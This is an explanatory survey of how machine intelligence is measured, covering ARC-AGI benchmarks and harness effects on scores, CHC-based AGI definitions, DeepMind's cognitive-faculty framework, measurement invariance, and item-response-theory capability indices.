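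Leike and Hutter point out another weakness of the original measure. An agent could score nearly as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's actions in a table that covers only a fixed number of initial steps, since later rewards add very little to the score. Nobody could fill in such a table, but an agent that had one would count as extremely intelligent, because the measure counts only the rewards an agent earns, not where its ability came from.

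### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes the source of an ability central to his definition of intelligence. He argues that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence that they could learn other things, while a chess program's skill may only be evidence that its programmers could learn other things.

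Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure depends on priors (what the system knows before it starts), experience (the practice or data it gets) and generalization difficulty (how far the new situations differ from those it has practised on). If two students who start with no Latin reach the same standard, one after 50 hours and the other after 500, their marks are equal, but the first learned ten times as efficiently.

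*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. For example, an old judge may learn new software slowly and still decide hard cases better than any colleague.

Chollet's formal definition uses program lengths, so it has the same difficulties with K. For his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), he more practically tried to make the priors equal. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, which Chollet considers close to people's innate knowledge. His definition requires equal priors, but he had to go to developmental psychology to find out what they are, so in that respect he uses part of a theory of cognition rather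 than replacing one.

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format in 2025 but made the rules more complicated, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, and it treats any score under 5% as probably noise.

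Equal priors are not enough if systems have very different amounts of experience. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once referred to the colours in a puzzle by ARC's numbering, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites this as evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, believes that developers' training data covered the format so densely, on purpose or not, that their models needed little adaptation to solve new puzzles. Chollet's definition requires knowing how much experience a system has had with a kind of task, and outsiders can't find this out for commercial models.

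### An ARC-AGI-3 game and its score

The foundation responded with games. Each one shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The designers used a rough version of Legg and Hutter's idea of program length to keep the games different. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. *Schema* (2026) notes that academic researchers generally get only the public set, so they can't repeat the official tests.

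The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, and the foundation uses this to turn Chollet's definition into a number. For each level, it divides the human baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If it is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An AI that beats the baseline gets limited extra credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that finishes the first three at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that needs twice as many actions on each of those levels scores 10%.

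The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% by the official formula.

Counting only actions also leaves out computation and training. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploration lowers a model's score under this formula but computation does not, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move. The count also begins only when the game starts, so it excludes whatever the model learned in training, which for Chollet is either prior knowledge or experience. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to keep the advantage from training small.

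### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to figures revised in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. All these scores are for the semi-private games.

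OpenAI had investigated the standard harness in July, puzzled by Sol's low score. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and the public games are easier than the others. But ARC Prize later found a larger gain in its own tests of Astra, which it ran at six levels of reasoning effort.

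| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that in the top row, Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beats Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many others had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score with the standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

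Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is Astra's real score depends partly on the comparison. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for ranking models. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Erasing a person's memory after each turn and leaving them only their notes would be a poor way to measure how well they learn a game.

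The adapter alone doesn't explain the 99.9% either. Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3% on easier games. The score can't be divided neatly between the model and the harness, because the effect of each depends on the other. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the adapter.

By Chollet's definition, the important question is what knowledge the harness contributes. The foundation had good evidence for refusing to count specially built harnesses in March. Researchers at Duke had built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers had apparently supplied a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others, so part of the 97.1%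 was due to them. The adapter contains no strategy for any game and only lets the model keep what it has worked out, so by Chollet's standard the 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra with a working memory, but not without one.

The distinction is harder to apply when a model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. Astra wrote these tools itself, but the human testers could not run code, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

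### What a pass establishes

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating AI systems from people even after the systems could finish the games. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

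A system can match humans in the number of actions it takes and still cost much more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers got roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation had considered counting time, computation and risk as well, but decided to use actions as a proxy for all of them. Under a definition based on efficiency, that decision affects the measured intelligence much as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's definition.

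ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark (scoring so high that it no longer separates the best systems) would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

That is a reasonable position, but it makes the definition less useful. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No one can test every skill, and generalizing from 55 games to all the others requires knowing which skills depend on the same abilities, which the definition doesn't specify. A single skill that people pick up easily and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI, but a low score doesn't always establish such a failure. Sol's 7.8% looked like one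 until OpenAI stopped the harness from deleting its reasoning.

The definition does rule out some bad arguments. Anyone who accepts it can explain why a superhuman chess program isn't generally intelligent, and why a score that depends on someone else's strategy doesn't count. It also gives test designers a reason to keep looking for things people learn easily and machines don't. ARC Prize is now considering how to test self-improving systems and open-ended innovation. Its definition of AGI already covered open-ended innovation in March, when the test was a set of puzzle games.

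## Can human cognitive abilities serve as the yardstick?

ARC Prize's definition of AGI doesn't specify which skills depend on the same abilities. Psychologists have studied this in people for over a century by giving many different tests to the same people and recording which scores correlate. They have produced lists of human abilities and tests for each, and AI researchers have begun to use both to measure machines.

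### Where the list comes from

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests. Spearman explained it by giving each person a single number, g, for general intelligence. In his model,

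score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

where the loading expresses how strongly the test depends on g. If all scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test, a puzzle test and an arithmetic test have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlations are then 0.56 for vocabulary and puzzles, 0.48 for vocabulary and arithmetic, and 0.42 for puzzles and arithmetic. A psychologist sees only the correlations and works backwards: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, whose square root is the vocabulary test's loading, 0.8.

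Three correlations are just enough to work out three loadings, so this example doesn't test the model. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit them. It did fail, because tests with similar content correlate more strongly than g alone allows. Psychologists therefore added more factors. The general method of finding a few unobserved variables that reproduce a table of correlations became known as factor analysis.

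Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is what they have learned. His student John Horn added more abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a survey of hundreds of data sets. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines their work into three layers, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

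### Differences between people

The CHC model summarises how people differ, and it could be correct without explaining how anybody thinks. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor, g, can appear even if no single process is used in all the tests. If the mind had 100 small, independent, equally important processes, and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 and have a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong g, although g would correspond to nothing in particular in the mind.

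Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree, because correlations require variation. If all adults could find their way around their own kitchens equally well, a test of this ability would correlate with nothing, and psychologists would drop it. Dropping it does no harm when they are comparing people. But a machine might lack an ability that all people have, and a list of abilities based on factor analysis could leave it out.

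### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC model, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop, as a blueprint. It defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and it scores systems on ten domains worth 10 points each. For each domain, it describes tasks and gives examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train for the test, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

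The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, with each domain converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 40 | 100 |
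| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
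| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **Total score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Memory retrieval includes avoiding false memories. One example question is what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. Neither model got any points for avoiding false memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system can hide a weakness by using a strength to compensate for it, and they call this a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of its work each time, as it does when programmers paste an entire codebase into its context window (the text it can process at once). They think this takes a lot of computation and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that misremembers facts can look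 them up with a search engine, but this doesn't give it a memory of its own past.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table is best read as a record of older models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best systems now reason better than GPT-5 did, but they don't indicate whether Astra would remember an address the next day.

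### What a total hides

GPT-5's ten domain scores average 57. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counts for 20% and the other nine domains share the rest equally, GPT-5 gets about 51. If we instead leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware, and weight the other nine equally, it gets 60.

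The result changes much more if strengths can't make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 for GPT-5 because one of its scores is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the cognitive profile, meaning the score on each ability, along with the total.

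Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a single number that penalises imbalance. He starts from a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s are the ten scores, as fractions of 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. No value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. He used domain scores that put GPT-5's total at 58% instead of 57%, which makes little difference.

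But the 24% depends on a technical choice. The formula can't be computed for negative p if any score is 0, so Fourati replaces every 0 with a floor of one millionth. This floor affects the averages, though he describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's result on the published scores rises from 24% to about 36%, and its geometric mean rises from about 15% to 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and say only that the models lack "appreciable" long-term memory storage, so their scores are too coarse to separate no memory from hardly any, or to justify either floor.

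Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for one version of the model and 10% for another. This is weak support, because ARC Prize deliberately made those puzzles hard for AI, and a percentage of puzzles solved is not on the same scale as an average over ten abilities.

His most useful illustration is a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. By the published scores, its ordinary mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%. Which figure better describes the improvement depends on how much the other abilities need memory. Neither formula can determine that. The CHC model can't either, because it describes which abilities correlate in people, not what a mind could do without one of them.

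### DeepMind's profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 leaves out the overall score. It draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking, as well as mental tests. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones at once.

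The two frameworks draw on overlapping research but divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the total score, while DeepMind has no separate faculty for it. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but the older Hendrycks framework gives 2 points out of 100 to understanding what other people believe and spreads some other social skills across the remaining domains. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor with people would therefore look better under the Hendrycks framework than under DeepMind's.

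In DeepMind's protocol, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because an odd format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty. The people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine.

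Testers still have to combine the results of several tasks into one score for each faculty. The simplest way is to add them up, but this again raises the question of whether strengths should make up for weaknesses, now within a single faculty. For example, they must decide what memory score to give a system that recalls facts perfectly but can't recall events. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model might work better than addition. They want every score to include an uncertainty estimate, partly because a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

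The framework assesses what a system accomplishes, not how, so it doesn't favour any particular design. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. They also expect machines to have some processes that people lack, and human percentiles are a poor measure of those. If a machine had an ability as foreign to people as a bat's echolocation, nearly everyone would score zero on a test of it, so the machine would be above the 99th percentile whether it was skilled or barely competent.

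### A competition to build the tests

The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems. To get the tests they lacked, they launched a competition on 17 March 2026 with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, with prizes totaling $200,000. DeepMind promised the results for 1 June.

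They came out that day, according to nocode.tech, a site about building software without programming. The site lists GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, among the four grand-prize winners. It also repeats complaints from the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, which won one of the smaller prizes, for executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, and a good player changes strategy. One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models spent five days of the game on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In another game, teams of creatures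 battle, and the player has to discover which types beat which. All five human testers found the games easy, but DeepMind's protocol requires a far larger, representative sample.

zxsimon also considered measuring metacognition with bets, since a model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and passing costs nothing. A player who wants to win as much as possible on average should answer only if they are more than 75% sure, so the decision to answer or pass reveals something about their confidence. This works only if the player does care about winning in this way, which is an assumption about people too but a much bolder one about a language model.

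The Haiku game shows the same difficulty. zxsimon attributes such failures to the sunk cost fallacy, the human tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. A model trained on human writing might have picked up that tendency, or it might have continued the plan already in its text. zxsimon finds it strange to describe language models as having cognitive abilities, and suggests what they have may need a new name.

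### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Using human tests on machines assumes what psychologists call measurement invariance, that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Technically, a test is invariant if two test takers with equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

where X is the score and θ is the ability. An English reasoning test isn't invariant between native speakers and beginners in English. A beginner who reasons just as well will get a lower score, because the test partly measures their English.

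Digit span is one of the oldest tests of short-term memory. A tester reads out digits at about one per second, and the person repeats them. Most adults can repeat about seven. The test is informative because the person has to hold the digits in mind after the sounds are gone, and people who can hold more also tend to reason better.

Digits typed into a language model stay in its context window while it answers. A person who could read the digits off a card would also get a perfect score, but that wouldn't show that they had a good memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 full marks for working memory in text, which includes recalling short lists of digits, but none for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 also gets full marks for the memory tasks, but scores 70 for reasoning. The memory tasks therefore can't distinguish between two models with very different reasoning scores.

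If the context window is a language model's working memory, seven digits are too few to strain it, and a tester could instead make the model keep track of hundreds of changing facts in a long document. That might be a good test of a limit that matters to machines, but the person and the machine would then have taken different tests. Deciding which has the better working memory would require a way to equate performance on long documents with performance on strings of digits, and that requires knowing how the two abilities correspond.

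Invariance can also fail because the order of difficulty differs between people and models. GPT-4 got full marks for writing clear paragraphs but none for questions about letters, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Any ordinary person who can write a good essay can answer that question. Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words, so their input doesn't directly show the letters. The letter questions therefore can't be measuring basic literacy in GPT-4 the way they do in a child, because GPT-4 failed them and still wrote clear paragraphs.

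The strongest evidence for giving people and machines the same tests is that tasks that are hard for people are often hard for machines too. Romero and colleagues cite experiments with simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. As a suitable measure of human difficulty rises, the success of AI systems falls, following much the same kind of curve. So human difficulty can help predict where a machine will fail. It is less clear that the reasons are the same. Longer sums, for example, have more steps, which makes them harder for almost anything that does them one step at a time.

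### Do language models have a g?

Psychologists usually test for invariance by fitting the same factor model to each group, then checking whether the loadings match and whether test takers of equal ability get the same average scores across groups. Doing this for machines requires giving the same tests to a population of models and a population of people.

In 2023, a group including Ryan Burnell, later the first author of DeepMind's framework, used factor analysis to study a collection of language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported that models' capabilities are interrelated, and asked in their title whether this indicates general intelligence or only achievement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that paper for a strong correlation between AI capabilities and the amount of training computation. They also cite Jin and colleagues, who in 2025 connected the factor analysis of human abilities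 with the capabilities of language models.

A general factor in machines may simply reflect how much computation was used to train them. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 20, 40 and 60 on history and 10, 30 and 50 on arithmetic. The scores on the two subjects correlate perfectly, but perhaps only because the larger models had more training in everything. If a developer then trained the small model only on arithmetic, it could reach 90 in arithmetic and stay at 20 in history. Something similar can happen with people, but schools don't usually have that much control over what a pupil learns.

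Romero and colleagues add that a population of models is an unstable reference point because it changes as fast as the field does. Factors found among the models of 2023 may not describe those of 2026. A general factor among models also would not show that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people. For instance, a weak and a strong model can both get a perfect score on digit span. A proper comparison of models and people would look for differences like this between the two groups.

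DeepMind's approach still needs invariance, even though it is neutral about mechanism. If a tester reports only that a system did better than 80% of people on certain memory tasks, it doesn't matter how the system did them. But calling the result a memory score suggests that the system would perform similarly on other memory tasks. Decades of research support that inference for people, but there is much less evidence that it holds for machines.

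### Which people?

Even if the tests were invariant, a comparison with people would depend on which people were chosen. For Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree implies. If a typical graduate scored 75%, GPT-5's 57% would be about three quarters of a graduate's score, rather than just over half. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, and they cite the Hendrycks framework among the earlier proposals.

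Many human baselines have basic methodological flaws. Romero and colleagues note that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They add that reviewers have found small samples, missing estimates of uncertainty, and cases where people and models answered different questions. Specialists averaged about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while recent models score 85–88%. Most people would probably do little better than guess on this test, so "above human level" could describe very different scores depending on who is tested.

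Romero and colleagues propose a scale on which a task's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population who could do it, rather than the share of people who were easy to recruit. With a base B of 10, a task that 2% of people can solve is at level 1.7. If 40% of university students can solve it, using students as the baseline would put it at level 0.4.

Romero and colleagues begin with the ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each of 18 abilities or kinds of knowledge a task demands. The ratings alone don't show how rare a given level of ability is. An item rated 3 should be one that 1 person in B³ can solve, where B is the scale's base. That is 1 in 1,000 if B is 10, but 1 in 64 if B is 4. They therefore estimate a separate base for each scale from human results, including those from two international school assessments and a large British health study, so that a level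 means the same thing on every scale.

None of these groups is a representative sample of the world's population, so a language model extrapolates from their results. It receives the question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate, and estimates how a different population would do. Its instructions are to consider age, access to schooling, how much people forget afterwards, and language. In tests where the model predicted a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, the best versions of the instructions produced small errors and mostly kept the items in the right order of difficulty. But extrapolating from some pupils in a school assessment to all of them is a much smaller step than extrapolating from pupils to everyone alive, including people who never went to school.

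After calibration, current AI systems reach higher levels in knowledge than in the other abilities. This fits the high scores for general knowledge in the earlier table, but part of the lead may come from the measurement scale. A fact can be rare among people because few had a reason to learn it, while a model trained on much of the world's writing may have encountered it many times.

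## Can a scale of AI progress be built from test results and task difficulty?

Another way to measure progress is to arrange tasks by difficulty and see how far up the list each system gets. This requires a measure of difficulty but no theory of cognition. The Epoch Capabilities Index infers difficulty from the successes and failures of AI systems. ADeLe, mentioned in the previous section, rates what each task demands. METR's time horizon uses how long tasks take people.

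### Ability and difficulty from one table of results

A student who gets 60% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 50% on a hard exam. Educational testers developed item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Its usual formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of solving an item, θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a test taker whose ability is 1 above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one whose ability is 1 below it has a 27% chance. Nobody can observe θ, a or b, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the results of many test takers on many items.

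Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a discrimination, each model gets a capability score, and the formula predicts what share of the benchmark the model solves. This lets Epoch compare models that have no useful test in common. Benchmarks hard enough to test 2026 models are too hard for 2023 models, for example, but models from the years between have taken some benchmarks from both periods. The reliability of the comparison depends on these overlapping results.

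If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, no prediction changes, because

(θ + 100) − (b + 100) = θ − b

We could also double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination, again without changing any prediction. The results don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point, so Epoch had to choose both. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 20% more capable than one at 125.

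### What "15 points a year" can mean

Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. That is roughly 60% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are about 24 points apart.

If the formula fits, the yearly gain of 15 points also predicts how much scores will rise on each benchmark. It multiplies the odds of success by e^(15a), where a is the benchmark's discrimination. With a discrimination of 0.1 per point, the odds go up by a factor of about 4.5 each year, so a model that scores 20% would be followed a year later by one that scores 53%, and a model that scores 90% by one that scores 98%. On a benchmark with twice the discrimination, the same gain would raise a score of 20% to 83%.

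It doesn't follow that each point is an equal amount of ability. If we write A for e^θ and B for e^b, the formula becomes

P = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

Every prediction is again the same, but each additional point now multiplies ability by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount, so steady growth in θ is exponential growth in A. No test result can show which of the two is the real ability. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, and that people who ask whether progress is exponential or stalling are relying on one that doesn't exist.

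Claims about changes in speed are slightly easier to defend. If an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, the second rise is 1.9 times the first, whatever zero and unit we choose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a claim of this kind. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

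Suppose the index scores in three successive years are 0, 10 and 29. The second gain is 1.9 times the first, but that ratio depends on treating the index's intervals as equal. If we convert the scores to a scale that doubles every 10 points, they become 1, 2 and 7.5, and the second gain is 5.5 times the first. Even a steady gain of 10 index points a year looks like acceleration on the new scale, because 0, 10 and 20 become 1, 2 and 4.

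The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 by including models Anthropic has not released. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

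### One number, several causes

The index gives each model a single number, which works only if abilities rise and fall together. Benchmark scores do tend to rise together, but this may only reflect how much computation and data went into training, as may the general factor among language models. For a model trained only on mathematics, the single number would predict too low a score on mathematics and too high a score on everything else.

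A proposal OpenAI published in November 2026 provides some evidence that the index combines different kinds of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Models learn to predict the next token in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI published its own models' results to start the comparison.

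In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the results barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from reasoning models and post-training. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. The 24 points that OpenAI's models gained on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore seem to have partly different causes from the points they have gained since. The index counts these points equally, even though they may not reflect the same abilities.

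Perplexity has a clearer unit than Epoch's index, but it is also an incomplete measure of progress. It misses everything that happens after pretraining, so it can't fully capture the differences between products such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

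### Rating what a task demands

Another weakness of item response theory, according to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, is that its numbers depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are in the collection. They also think that average scores provide little information about individual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a well-known mathematics competition, but a prediction based only on this figure would give it the same 79.8% chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

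Their alternative, ADeLe, describes each test item by what it requires. It has 18 scales: 11 for abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for things that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and the instructions give three example items for every level. In the Sally-Anne test, one of the illustrations, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

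One of the two extra scales, volume, deals with questions that combine many easy parts. If a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time, and a tester gives credit only when all ten are right, the model will pass about 60% of the time, which makes it seem worse at arithmetic than it is. The other extra scale, atypicality, measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. Zhou and colleagues separately rate how hard the answer is to guess.

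A language model rated each of 16,108 items from existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with people's. Zhou and colleagues then gave the items to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted how each model's success fell as the demand rose and summarised the curve as an ability score. Unlike a score from item response theory, this score doesn't depend on how other models did.

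Suppose a system's scores on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the task's demands on every ability except the second, where it scores 2 and the task demands 4. Zhou and colleagues therefore predict that the system will fail because it has too little of the second ability. Adding up the numbers would lead to the opposite prediction, since the system's total ability is 9 and the task's total demand is 5.

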